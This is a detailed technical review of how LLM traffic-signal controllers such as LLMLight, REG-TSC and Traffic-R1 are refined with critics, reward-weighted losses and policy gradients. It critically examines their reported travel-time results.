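GPT-4 first controls the simulated junctions, and a program saves each prompt with GPT-4's reasoning and chosen phase. Before any of this becomes training data, a critic checks it. The critic is a network that gives phase $a$ the score $Q(o,a)$ after observation $o$. Lai and colleagues train it in the simulator, with a reward such as minus the queue length, to make this quantity small on average:

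$$\left(R(o_t,a_t)+\gamma \max_{a} Q(o_{t+1},a)-Q(o_t,a_t)\right)^2$$

The estimate for the current choice should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next choice. Suppose a phase leaves 10 cars waiting, for a reward of −10, the best next phase has an estimate of −50, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is −10 + 0.9 × (−50) = −55. If the current estimate is −70, training moves it up towards −55.

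The filter keeps one of GPT-4's decisions only if the critic gives no other phase a higher score. Every remaining demonstration therefore pairs GPT-4's written reasoning with a phase that the critic scored highest.

This removes many of the teacher's mistakes before the model can copy them. In an earlier version of the paper, the imitation-only model produced shorter average travel times than GPT-4 on three of the five recorded traffic datasets and slightly longer ones on the other two.

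The filter may also do some harm. It discards every situation in which GPT-4 and the critic disagree. Those situations are probably harder than average, so the copy is trained on fewer hard examples.

The critic is also a strong controller. In the code that Lai and colleagues published, the critic is Advanced-CoLight, a reinforcement-learning network that shares information between neighbouring junctions. When Advanced-CoLight controls the lights on the Hangzhou 1 dataset, the average journey takes 304.47 seconds, compared with 318.71 under GPT-4 and at least 310 under every version of LightGPT.

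### Ranking the model's own replies

For refinement, the same critic scores the model's own replies, four per prompt. The published code collects all the replies in one pass before refinement begins, so they are on-policy at the start but become outdated as the model changes.

The full loss adds a second term to the ranking formula given earlier:

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big\{1+\sum_{q_i>q_j}\Big[e^{\,p_j-p_i}+e^{\,2p_{j*}-2\beta-p_i-p_j}\Big]\Big\}$$

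As before, $q$ is a reply's score and $p$ is its average log-probability. $p_{j*}$ is the lowest $p$ among the replies that score higher than reply $j$, and $\beta$ is a margin the researchers choose.

The first exponential shrinks when the better reply becomes more likely or the worse one less likely. The second grows when the worse reply becomes less likely, so it pushes the other way. For the worse reply the two pushes cancel when the exponents are equal, which happens at

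$$p_j = p_{j*}-\beta$$

The loss makes a worse reply less likely if the reply is above this boundary, and more likely if it is below. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the least likely of the better replies averages −0.3 per token (a typical token probability of 74 per cent), the boundary is −0.4, or 67 per cent. Training will then make a worse reply at −0.2 less likely, but it will make one at −0.6 more likely, even though the critic rated the phase it chose lower.

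The loss limits how far training lowers the probability of bad replies. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it after observing that a fine-tuned model's poor answers are still mostly reasonable text. A reply that picks the wrong phase may describe every queue correctly and go wrong only in its last sentence. Lowering that reply's probability without limit also lowers the probability of its good sentences.

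Wang and colleagues measured the damage on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, with a Llama model of 7 billion weights. They also checked how often the model gave a correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one:

| Training | Problems solved | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| With ranking, no constraint | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| With ranking and constraint | 26.1% | 81.4% |

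Without the constraint, the model became the best of the three at telling good solutions from bad ones but lost most of its ability to write good ones. Accuracy rose and then fell as Wang and colleagues increased $\beta$, which sets the size of the margin.

The same paper includes a simpler method, which imitates the best of the model's own answers and never trains the model to make any answer less likely. Averaged over four models, imitating the original solutions scored 24.8 per cent, the simpler method 29.0 and constrained ranking 29.9. So most of the gain came from training on good fresh samples, and the ranking added about one point. If the same holds for traffic control, LightGPT could have got much of its benefit from refinement by imitating whichever of its four replies the critic scored highest.

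### A small gain in travel time

On Hangzhou 1, refinement shortened the average journey for all five base models that Lai and colleagues tried, by between 0.3 and 1.0 per cent. For Llama2-13B the sequence was:

| Version | Average travel time on Hangzhou 1 |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 722.72 s |
| Imitation only | 312.43 s |
| Imitation and refinement | 310.78 s |

Refinement accounts for 1.65 seconds of a total improvement of 412 seconds, or 0.4 per cent. Refinement looks better when compared with the critic's own 304.47 seconds, which suggests that the imitation-only model could improve by about 8 seconds. Refinement achieved roughly a fifth of that.

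These figures are not very stable. In the earlier version of the paper, the imitation-only model scored 316.4 seconds on the same traffic and the refined one 311.76, a gain of 4.64 seconds. The imitation-only score changed by 4 seconds between versions, more than twice the gain reported in the final version. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the effect for any one model, but the improvement across all five models is better evidence that the effect is real.

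 Travel time may also understate what refinement did, because much of every journey is driving that no traffic light can shorten. The earlier version of the paper also reports average waiting time at junctions:

| Dataset | Travel time, imitation only → refined | Change | Waiting time, imitation only → refined | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 277.60 → 274.03 s | −1.3% | 48.21 → 43.24 s | −10.3% |
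| Jinan 2 | 272.24 → 266.94 s | −1.9% | 48.78 → 40.34 s | −17.3% |
| Jinan 3 | 261.34 → 260.17 s | −0.4% | 45.02 → 41.00 s | −8.9% |
| Hangzhou 1 | 316.40 → 311.76 s | −1.5% | 49.92 → 42.84 s | −14.2% |
| Hangzhou 2 | 333.42 → 330.71 s | −0.8% | 68.99 → 64.16 s | −7.0% |

Waiting time fell by more seconds than travel time on every dataset. That would be impossible if waiting time were just the part of each car's journey spent standing still, so the average must weight some waits more heavily than others. Refinement may have mostly helped a few cars that had been waiting a long time in short queues. Following the prompt's advice to put long queues first would tend to leave those cars waiting.

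Refinement was also cheap. Lai and colleagues put the cost of collecting GPT-4's decisions at $135.53, imitation at $11.60 and refinement at $5.52, though they do not separately list the cost of training the critic.

### Why there was so little left to gain

The main reason is probably the filter. The critic had already chosen which actions the model would imitate, so its scores for the model's replies mostly repeated information from that training. The scores could add something only in situations the filter had removed, in situations where the model had failed to learn the critic's choice, and in ranking the phases other than the best one.

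The name "imitation-only" is therefore a little misleading. The ablation (a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes) measures what the second stage adds to a model that has already benefited from reward information, not what reward information adds to plain imitation. Refining a model trained on all of GPT-4's decisions, good and bad, would come closer to measuring that.

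The final paper does report a result for training without the filter, but the number is doubtful. For Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, it reports that filtering the demonstrations cut the average journey from 788.93 to 331.32 seconds. The larger number is almost identical to the 788.98 seconds that another table gives for a different model, Qwen2-7B, without fine-tuning, while the ablation table gives 621.80 for that same model. A figure may have ended up in the wrong cell. It would also be strange for unfiltered demonstrations to do so much harm, since GPT-4 averaged 318.71 seconds on this traffic when it followed every one of those decisions.

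The uniform junctions also matter because every prompt lists the same four phases, so a demonstration at one junction is practice for all of them. No unusual junction shape makes up 5 per cent of the data but a larger share of the errors. Lai and colleagues also appear to have trained their Hangzhou models on Hangzhou 1, so this ablation measures refinement on familiar traffic, where imitation is least likely to fail.

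The ranking loss also provides little training signal when the model already imitates the controller well. If the model picks the same phase 90 per cent of the time for a given prompt, all four replies will agree in about 66 per cent of cases, and the model will learn nothing from comparing them.

### The comparison with PPO

Lai and colleagues also trained a version of LightGPT with PPO. The reward was minus the queue length at the model's own junction, and a small network attached to the language model's last layer estimated the baseline. They report difficulty getting training to converge. On Hangzhou 1 the result was 315.32 seconds, worse than both the critic-ranked model (310.78) and the imitation-only one (312.43).

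This result is hard to interpret because LLMLight does not state which model PPO started from. If it started from the imitation-only model, PPO made a good controller about 3 seconds worse. If it started from the original Llama2-13B, PPO cut the average journey from 722.72 to 315.32 seconds without any demonstrations, and the imitation stage was nearly unnecessary at these junctions. LLMLight likens its set-up to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually starts from a fine-tuned model, but this is only weak evidence that PPO started from the imitation-only model.

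Even the claim that PPO did worse than imitation depends on which version of the paper the imitation score comes from. In the earlier version, imitation scored 316.4 seconds on Hangzhou 1, slightly worse than PPO. On Jinan 1, PPO scored 275.35 seconds, compared with 277.60 for imitation in the earlier version and 274.03 for critic ranking. PPO's clearest weakness was waiting time on Hangzhou 1, at 50.63 seconds compared with 38.64 for critic ranking.

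The two refinement methods also received different feedback. PPO's reward was based on the queue at one junction, while the critic was a trained network whose design draws on neighbouring junctions. Some of the critic's advantage may come from that extra information rather than the ranking loss. Lai and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues as evidence of PPO's difficulties, but Wang and colleagues did not include PPO in their comparison. Later traffic controllers have used policy gradients as their main refinement method.

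### Tests on unfamiliar traffic

The strongest claims for LLMLight concern traffic it was not trained on. Lai and colleagues ran four tests on such traffic, comparing LightGPT with reinforcement-learning networks and with Maxpressure, a hand-written rule that gives the green light to the lanes where the difference between upstream and downstream queues is largest.

In the transfer test, models trained in Jinan controlled traffic lights in Hangzhou, and vice versa. The reinforcement-learning networks got noticeably worse, especially on Jinan 1 and Hangzhou 1, but LightGPT did not. The next test moved the models to a network of 196 junctions in Manhattan, where most of the reinforcement-learning networks did much worse than Maxpressure. The best of them came closer to LightGPT on travel time, but their cars waited 50 to 58 per cent longer than LightGPT's.

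The third test used synthetic traffic about four times as heavy as the recorded datasets. The increase was larger for the Hangzhou models because they had trained on Hangzhou 1, one of the quieter hours. According to the paper, 2,983 cars entered the network in that hour and 32,000 in the synthetic hour. The last test ran for 24 hours, including the morning and evening rush, with models trained only on Jinan 1. In both tests, the reinforcement-learning networks did worse than Maxpressure, and LightGPT did best.

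This is good evidence that the fully trained Llama2-13B copes with changes in traffic better than those networks do. It cannot show that refinement is the reason, because none of the four tests included the imitation-only model.

A simpler explanation for much of the robustness is that LightGPT's prompt contains a rule based on comparing queues, and such rules seem to transfer well. Maxpressure, which compares queues and has no training, also held up better than most of the reinforcement-learning networks. GPT-4, with the same prompt and no fine-tuning, came within about 2 per cent of the refined model's travel time on all five recorded datasets. A model that has learned to follow the prompt reliably might do well in Manhattan even without refinement.

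Lai and colleagues make a related argument against the worry that LightGPT merely copies its critic. They point out that the model never receives the critic's best phase as a label during refinement, and that reinforcement-learning controllers degrade on unfamiliar traffic while LightGPT does not. The second point suggests that LightGPT learned something different from the critic. But the filtered demonstrations do contain the critic's best phase, and the difference could come from the prompt and GPT-4's written reasoning, both of which the model had before refinement.

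The critic's fragility is a problem for using this method in rare conditions. If networks like Advanced-CoLight make bad choices in traffic they weren't trained on, their scores for other controllers' choices are probably unreliable there too. Refining LightGPT for extreme traffic would then require a critic trained on extreme traffic.

The Manhattan test is also less demanding for LightGPT than a test with 196 junctions might seem. LightGPT reads the queues at one junction at a time, so it repeats the same task at each. The junctions still have four arms, and the prompt still lists the same four phases. None of the four tests changes the structure of the task, but REG-TSC later did, with LLMLight as one of its baselines.

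## Traffic lights at junctions of different shapes: REG-TSC

REG-TSC, which Li and colleagues introduced in October 2025, controls traffic lights in road networks whose junctions differ in shape, lanes and signal phases. Li and colleagues tested the same model with and without its refinement stage on six sets of simulated traffic. This is the most direct test available of whether refinement helps an imitation-trained controller in varied conditions.

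The simulations cover 17 junctions in Jinan, 19 in Hangzhou and 177 in Yizhuang, an area of Beijing. Each road network has a lighter and a heavier traffic dataset, and each run lasts half an hour. The Jinan and Hangzhou datasets share names with LLMLight's but use different road networks, so travel times from the two papers aren't comparable.

### One format for every junction

LLMLight's prompt always lists the same four phases. REG-TSC's prompt first describes the junction, giving its roads, their incoming lanes and the phases available. It defines each phase by the movements it allows, each written as a lane that cars leave and a lane that they enter. It then counts the cars queuing in each lane and the cars approaching in the far, middle and near thirds of it. Added up by phase, an example from the paper looks like this:

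| Phase | Cars queuing | Cars approaching (far / middle / near) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 / 3 / 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 / 1 / 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 / 1 / 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 / 3 / 1 |

A junction with three roads needs fewer lines, and one with six phases needs more. Phase 4 may mean something different at another junction, so the model has to read the definitions to determine which cars a phase would release.

The prompt also includes rules of thumb that long queues near the stop line should go first, no phase should send cars into a road that is almost full, and no lane should wait forever. As with LLMLight, part of the controller's skill may come from this advice.

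When an emergency vehicle is near, a separate component looks up similar past cases and adds advice to the prompt. In the example above, an ambulance is 277 metres from the stop line with cars queuing ahead of it, and the advice is to clear its lane. Only Phase 4 clears that lane, but it also has the longest queue, so a controller that ignored the ambulance would have made the same choice.

### Imitating GPT-4o Mini

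The teacher is GPT-4o Mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and the student is Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. GPT-4o Mini controls the simulated junctions, and Li and colleagues keep the decisions that earned good rewards and use them as demonstrations.

The imitation-only model has therefore already benefited from reward information, as LLMLight's had. But LLMLight filtered its demonstrations with a critic that estimates long-run results. REG-TSC's reward scores a decision by what happens to the queues soon afterwards, so a phase that empties a queue into a road about to jam could pass REG-TSC's filter.

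### Choosing where to practise

In the refinement stage, the model controls the junctions itself. Each type of junction has its own buffer, which stores each prompt with the model's reply and the reward. Without separate buffers, the most common type of junction would supply most of the training data.

Li and colleagues then draw more samples from the types where the model does worst. If $\bar r_k$ is the mean reward for type $k$ and $\bar r_{\min}$ is the lowest of these means, the share of samples from type $k$ is

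$$s_k = \frac{1/(\bar r_k + |\bar r_{\min}| + \varepsilon)}{\sum_j 1/(\bar r_j + |\bar r_{\min}| + \varepsilon)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and prevents division by zero. With three types of junction, the rule gives:

| Mean rewards | Share of best type | Share of middle type | Share of worst type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 and 0.5 | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| 0.5, −0.5 and −1 | 5% | 14% | 81% |
| 2, 1 and −1 | 3% | 4% | 93% |

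The second row shows the rewards from the first with 1.5 subtracted from each. This leaves the gaps between the types unchanged but raises the worst type's share from 47 to 81 per cent.

The absolute value causes this. If the lowest mean is 0.5, the worst type's denominator is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1. If the lowest mean is −1, the denominator is −1 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.1, as it is for any other negative value. The rule is therefore gentle while every type has a clearly positive mean, but very sharp once one mean drops to zero or below. If the reward measures changes in the queues, a mean could fall that low just because rush hour is starting and every phase leaves more cars waiting than before.

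A low mean reward also doesn't show that practice will help. A cramped junction may score badly however well the model controls it, and the rule would still give it most of the practice. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in *Multi-Task GRPO*, where they trained one model on several kinds of puzzle. Weighting the tasks by lowest reward put almost all the weight on whichever task was currently worst, and the model hardly trained on one of the others after the early steps. REG-TSC's rule is slightly less extreme because it always leaves the other junction types a few per cent of the practice.

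Ramesh and colleagues fixed the problem by also accounting for how fast each task was improving, and by resampling so that prompts with no training signal did not distort each task's intended share. Their method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points compared with standard GRPO, which gave all tasks equal weight. This is decent evidence that how training is divided among tasks can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues do not report a comparison with equal weighting for traffic.

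### Multiplying by the raw reward

The model then trains on the sampled replies with the reward-weighted loss described earlier. With the buffers included, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k s_k \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y,r)\sim B_k}\big[\, r \log P_\theta(Y \mid X)\,\big]$$

where $B_k$ is the buffer for type $k$, $X$ a prompt, $Y$ the model's stored reply and $r$ its reward. The appeal of such a loss is that it needs only the ordinary imitation software and one extra number per example.

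Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, give a justification for losses of this form. Let $u$ be the reply's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The quantity that training ought to raise is the average of $r u$. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$,

$$r u \;\ge\; r\,(1 + \log u) \qquad \text{if } r \ge 0$$

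Lowering the loss raises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the expected reward. If $r$ is negative, the inequality reverses and the right-hand side is no longer a lower bound.

An example shows the problem with negative rewards. Suppose a bad reply has a reward of −1 and a probability of 10 per cent. Cutting its probability to 1 per cent raises the expected reward by 0.09, and cutting it again to 0.1 per cent raises it by only 0.009. But $\log P$ drops by 2.3 each time, so the second cut lowers the loss as much as the first, and so does each further tenfold cut.

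Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that this does little harm when the samples are fresh, because a model seldom writes a reply to which it assigns a very low probability, but training on stored replies reuses them however unlikely they have become. On school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way got much worse as it moved away from the model that had written the samples. To prevent this, they multiply the weight of each bad reply by $u$, capped at 1, so that the push fades as the reply becomes less likely.

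The sampling rule could make the problem worse. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* that, for two simple kinds of policy, repeated training on the same samples has no stable end point if negative weights outweigh positive ones in a given situation. In the last row of the table, the worst type has a mean reward of −1, so its negative weights outweigh its positive ones on average, and it supplies 93 per cent of the samples. The proof assumes fixed data and unlimited reuse, so Li and colleagues could avoid this instability by refilling the buffers often or stopping early. Their refined model did not break down.

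The loss subtracts no baseline, so positive rewards also cause a problem, though a milder one. Mukherjee and colleagues note that rewards between 9 and 10 produce updates about ten times as large as rewards between 0 and 1, even though good and bad replies differ by the same amount. A wide junction that can release ten cars at a time could therefore influence training much more than a narrow one that releases two.

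This partly undoes the sampling rule. In the first row of the table, the worst type supplies 47 per cent of the samples but has a mean reward of 0.5. Multiplying each type's share by its mean reward gives total weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.24, so the type the model handles best still has the largest weight. The part of the reward that all replies share cancels out on average with fresh samples but not with stored ones, so the model keeps imitating its own old replies, most strongly where it was already doing well.

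Subtracting a baseline from each junction type's rewards would help. On stored samples, a baseline would both reduce noise and change what the model learns, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains. Even standardised rewards might not give every junction type equal influence. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixed tasks with GRPO, which standardises rewards, and sampled every task equally often (*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*). The squared size of the updates from simple arithmetic was still up to 33 times that from harder mathematics, although the model had little left to learn about arithmetic after early training. Rewards, advantages and reply lengths did not explain the difference.

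A short-term queue reward also tends to encourage mediocre decisions. *OracleTSC* (Jacob, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward, the fall in the number of waiting cars over one decision. In a simulated run with a small untuned language model, nearly 70 per cent of decisions shortened the queues by fewer than 2.5 cars. Rewarding small improvements often led to a controller that did too little until the junction was saturated, at which point no phase could clear it. *OracleTSC* therefore subtracted a fixed threshold from the reward so that weak decisions received negative rewards. The same change to REG-TSC would create many more negative rewards, so it would also need a limit on how much they can change the model. *CuraLight* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, uses a separate loss for bad decisions.

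### A large gain on all six traffic sets

Despite these weaknesses, refinement improved the model on every set. The table gives average travel times in seconds:

| Traffic | GPT-4o Mini (teacher) | LLMLight | Imitation only | Refined | Cut from refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 245.17 | 222.10 | 266.38 | 214.04 | 19.6% |
| Jinan 2 | 296.97 | 248.35 | 290.70 | 238.62 | 17.9% |
| Hangzhou 1 | 276.75 | 258.98 | 270.04 | 246.72 | 8.6% |
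| Hangzhou 2 | 292.91 | 290.29 | 339.19 | 284.25 | 16.2% |
| Yizhuang 1 | 470.16 | 452.59 | 454.42 | 401.59 | 11.6% |
| Yizhuang 2 | 561.75 | 521.01 | 537.46 | 478.30 | 11.0% |

Refinement also cut the average waiting time by 11 to 30 per cent. The refined model had shorter queues and emergency waiting times than the imitation-only model on all six sets.

Imitation had a smaller effect than refinement. Journeys took between 275 and 580 seconds under Llama 3.1-8B without fine-tuning, and imitation shortened them by 3 to 19 per cent. Summed over the six sets, the two stages saved 503 seconds, of which refinement accounts for 295, or 59 per cent. In LLMLight's experiment on Hangzhou traffic, refinement accounted for 0.4 per cent of the saving.

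The refined model was also 3 to 20 per cent faster than its teacher on every set. The imitation-only model, trained on filtered decisions, was faster than the teacher on four sets and slower on two, by 9 per cent on Jinan 1 and 16 per cent on Hangzhou 2.

Refinement may have done more for REG-TSC than for LLMLight because the junctions had different shapes. But REG-TSC's imitation-only model was also slower than LLMLight on all six sets, so refinement may have been making up for a poor first stage. Running REG-TSC's refinement on a network of identical junctions would help separate the two explanations.

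The size of the gain in Yizhuang also depends on the measure. Average waits there fell by 14 and 29 per cent, but average queues fell by only 3 and 2 per cent. The average number of cars waiting is the total waiting time divided by the length of the run, so average waits and queues should fall by about the same proportion. Either the queue measure must count something other than all waiting cars, or the two averages cover different cars.

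### Emergency vehicles

Li and colleagues sent six emergency vehicles through each simulation. The table shows their average waiting time in seconds. The last column is for a refined model without the emergency component. That component retrieves past cases and adjusts how much the model reasons.

| Traffic | GPT-4o Mini | Imitation only | Refined | Refined, no emergency component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
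| Jinan 1 | 103.33 | 62.50 | 11.83 | 29.50 |
| Jinan 2 | 172.50 | 133.33 | 54.50 | 63.17 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 81.33 | 93.00 | 28.83 | 110.83 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 111.17 | 225.83 | 129.67 | 149.83 |
| Yizhuang 1 | 218.33 | 252.33 | 127.45 | 146.24 |
| Yizhuang 2 | 264.67 | 184.67 | 132.17 | 180.83 |

Refinement cut the waits by 28 to 81 per cent. The refined and imitation-only models both had the component, so it doesn't explain the difference. On every one of the six sets except Hangzhou 1, a refined model without the component got emergency vehicles through faster than an imitation-only model with it.

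This is encouraging for rare events, but a single vehicle could change the averages a lot. On Jinan 1, the six vehicles waited a total of 375 seconds under the imitation-only model and 71 under the refined one. One ambulance stuck for about five minutes would account for the difference.

Each figure also appears to come from a single run. Li and colleagues report 78 emergency waiting times across all their controllers, and 76 of these are a whole number of seconds divided by six, as one run with six vehicles would produce. Averages over several runs would usually have other fractions. Li and colleagues report no spread between runs for any measure.

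On Hangzhou 2, emergency vehicles waited 130 seconds under the refined model and 111 under GPT-4o Mini. Two other controllers had shorter waits than the refined model by about a second or less. On Yizhuang 1, emergency vehicles waited 118 seconds under PressLight, a reinforcement-learning network, and 127 under the refined model. LLMLight also had slightly shorter average waits for all traffic than the refined model on Jinan 1 and Hangzhou 2, and shorter queues on Jinan 2, Hangzhou 2 and Yizhuang 2.

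### Other possible sources of the gain

The comparison between the imitation-only and refined models is good in several respects. They share a base model, a teacher, a prompt and an emergency component, and refinement has a much larger advantage than in LLMLight. Random variation is unlikely to explain a cut of 9 to 20 per cent on all six sets, but it could still affect the individual figures. For example, in Jinan the imitation-only model fell behind its teacher in the lighter traffic, while in Hangzhou it fell behind in the heavier traffic, and there is no obvious reason for the reversal.

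The comparison can't show which part of refinement helped. The refined model had more training, and that training used situations the model had reached itself, included rewards, and gave extra practice on the junction types where it performed poorly. Any one of these differences could improve the controller without the others.

The simplest control would be more imitation training. Li and colleagues could have continued the first stage for as many steps as refinement took, using new filtered decisions from GPT-4o Mini. They could also have used DAgger, since GPT-4o Mini can answer questions about any situation the student reaches. If either had closed most of the gap between the imitation-trained model and the refined one, the rewards in the second stage would not have been the main reason for the improvement. The refined model beat its teacher on all six sets, but this is weak evidence that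 more imitation would have fallen short, because filtered imitation also beat the teacher on four.

The paper credits the whole second stage with improving control across different kinds of junctions, but it never changes the sampling rule on its own. Ordinary reward-weighted training might have given the same result. Repeating the refinement with uniform sampling would measure the effect of the priority rule.

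Li and colleagues give no results by junction type, which is the biggest omission. An average journey in Jinan passes through junctions of several shapes, so a saving of 52 seconds could come from all of them or from a few busy four-armed ones. If it came only from the four-armed ones, refinement would have improved a common skill without improving performance in rare conditions. The simulator records what happens at every junction, so a breakdown by type should be possible without further training.

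The models also appear to have trained on the same networks they controlled in these six tests, since Li and colleagues describe a separate experiment for unfamiliar traffic. The table therefore shows that refinement improves control of a mixed network the model has trained on, but not how a refined model would handle a junction shape that was absent from its training.

### Where the 42 per cent comes from

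The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a 42 per cent cut in travel time compared with other methods. This figure does not measure the effect of refinement alone. It matches REG-TSC's reduction relative to the average travel time of the ten competing controllers on each traffic set, which averages exactly 42.0 per cent over the six sets.

Several of those ten hardly worked. On Jinan 1, cars under a network called AttendLight took 811 seconds on average and spent 774 of those seconds waiting. A run lasts 1,800 seconds, so if cars arrived steadily and none got through, the average time on the road by the end would be about 900 seconds. AttendLight, CoLight and Advanced-CoLight all averaged above 600 seconds on every set.

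Those networks can probably do better. In CuraLight's experiments on a Jinan road network of the same size, Guo and colleagues report 319 seconds for AttendLight in heavier traffic. They also found that Maxpressure, the hand-written rule that compares queues and needs no training, beat LLMLight on all five of their main traffic sets. Li and colleagues did not include Maxpressure, so it isn't clear whether REG-TSC would beat it.

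LLMLight was the best of the ten competitors on five of the six sets, and REG-TSC's journeys were 2 to 11 per cent shorter than LLMLight's. The two largest gains, 11 and 8 per cent, were on the two Yizhuang sets. The two systems also differ in their prompts and in REG-TSC's emergency component, which by itself shortened journeys by 3 to 8 per cent. Without that component, the refined REG-TSC was slower than LLMLight on three sets and faster on three.

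### From Hangzhou to extreme traffic in Beijing

Li and colleagues also trained REG-TSC and the other trainable controllers on Hangzhou 2 and tested them in Yizhuang with 10,500 cars in half an hour and no emergency vehicles. Cars waited an average of 341 seconds under REG-TSC and more than 775 seconds under the reinforcement-learning networks. Average queues under those networks were at least about four times as long as under REG-TSC.

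Some of those networks had already kept cars waiting for more than 700 seconds in ordinary Yizhuang traffic, so their failure here is weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliar conditions. MPLight and PressLight are more informative because they averaged 232 and 275 seconds on Yizhuang 1 but did much worse in the transfer test, while REG-TSC still kept traffic moving.

The load on a typical junction could have been higher or lower than in training. The number of new cars per junction fell from about 4.3 a minute to 2.0, but each car may cross more junctions in the larger network.

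As in LLMLight's tests on unfamiliar traffic, the reported results for the extreme test omit the imitation-only model, so they don't show whether refinement caused REG-TSC's advantage. On ordinary Yizhuang traffic, the imitation-only model had waits of 197 and 319 seconds, far below those of the networks that collapsed, so it might also have passed the extreme test.

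## Later traffic controllers trained by reinforcement learning

LLMLight got worse results from PPO than from ranking replies with a critic, and REG-TSC multiplied the imitation loss by the reward. Most later traffic controllers use policy gradients instead. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a small model, first on experts' choices and then in a simulator. *DGLight* (Yu, 2026) used GRPO to continue training one of LLMLight's models. Jacob and colleagues trained OracleTSC with PPO, and *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied a modified GRPO to expressway on-ramps. The exception is CuraLight, by Guo and colleagues, which refines its model with a weighted form of imitation.

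| System | Imitation stage | Source of the reward | Conditions left out of training | Imitation-only comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-R1 | Rewards for matching experts | Experts, then a simulator | New cities, incidents | In charts only |
| DGLight | Inherited from LLMLight | A frozen critic | Traffic the critic never trained on | Yes, but the starting model may already be refined |
| OracleTSC | None | Change in the queue after one decision | A junction with different phases | No |
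| CuraLight | Yes | A critic and a panel of language models | A larger network | Yes, on one traffic set |
| Continuation-aware GRPO | None | Cars leaving the expressway over 12 minutes | New demand patterns, a second simulator | No |

### Copying experts' choices but not their words

Traffic-R1 starts from Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion weights. Its first dataset covers 3,000 traffic situations. For each one, a language model suggested a phase, a simulator checked the effect, and two human traffic controllers accepted or corrected the choice. The dataset includes the final phase but no reasoning.

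Zou and colleagues let the model write its own reasoning and reward it when the reply ends in the expert's phase. Leaving aside a smaller reward for correct formatting, the expected reward for a prompt $X$ is

$$\sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid X)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid X, z)$$

where $z$ is a piece of reasoning and $a^*$ the expert's phase. Only the phase affects the reward, so training doesn't spend most of its effort on matching a teacher's wording, as ordinary imitation of a 200-token reply does. But the highest score still goes to a model that always agrees with the experts. The first stage is therefore still imitation in its aim, and it will copy any gaps in the experts' judgement.

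In the second stage, the model controls a simulated grid of 16 junctions with random traffic. The reward depends on queues and waiting times over a whole run, and every decision gets an equal share of it. If a run with 19 good decisions and one that jams a road earns less than the average for its group, training makes all 20 decisions less likely. Good decisions turn up more often in good runs, so these errors average out eventually, but this takes a lot of simulation. Yu criticises Traffic-R1 on this point and uses a critic to score each decision separately.

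Zou and colleagues report that removing either stage made the controller worse, though they show this only in charts and give no numbers in the text. They also trained the same base model by ordinary imitation, and it did worse than Traffic-R1 on unfamiliar road networks. They describe the training data as identical, but the imitation model also learned from a reinforcement-learning network's actions, with explanations written by GPT-4. Those extra data could explain its weaker results.

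### New cities and unexpected incidents

Zou and colleagues tested Traffic-R1 on traffic from Jinan and Hangzhou that it had not been trained on. Average journeys were 1.5 to 7.3 per cent shorter than under Maxpressure, the hand-written queue rule. Llama 3.3-70B, a much larger model with no traffic training, came within 2.3 per cent of Traffic-R1 on all five traffic sets. Training therefore gave a small model roughly the same skill that a large one has when it is only prompted.

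The comparisons with reinforcement-learning networks are harder to trust. The October 2025 version of the paper reports two results for each network on each traffic set, one after training on the synthetic grid and one after training on the test traffic. For Advanced-CoLight, the average journey on Jinan 1 takes 347.31 seconds after training on the synthetic grid and 247.31 after training on the test traffic. On Hangzhou 1 the figures are 485.32 and 285.32. Across five networks and five traffic sets, 24 of the 25 pairs differ by an exact whole number of seconds, which should happen in about one pair in 100 if the figures came from separate simulations. Zou and colleagues do not explain this, and at least one set of figures is probably unreliable. Even if the figures are correct, they contradict the claim that Traffic-R1 beats every network trained on the test traffic, because Advanced-CoLight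 was faster on three of the five sets.

All of these junctions have the same four phases. Guo and colleagues later tried Traffic-R1 on networks of mixed junctions, where journeys were 4 to 55 per cent longer under it than under Maxpressure. Gemma 3 12B, an open model with no traffic training, also beat it on all five sets. Guo and colleagues were testing a competitor and may not have set it up well, but the result fits the suspicion that training on one kind of junction does not carry over to others.

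Zou and colleagues also tested incidents, which they had left out of training. They took 200 short descriptions from traffic departments' records, such as a school bus loading children in the eastbound lane, and checked whether the model chose the phase that the traffic managers had used:

| Controller | Share of incidents answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| LLMLight, 7 billion weights | 42% |
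| Traffic-R1, 3 billion | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 93% |

The two general models had no traffic training, so most of this ability seems to come from ordinary language training. Traffic-R1's achievement is having this ability in a small model, and it may have kept some knowledge that LLMLight lost during imitation training. Some of the test's answers are also debatable. The phase marked correct is east-west for an accident in the eastbound lane, but north-south for cars that have spun out in the westbound lane.

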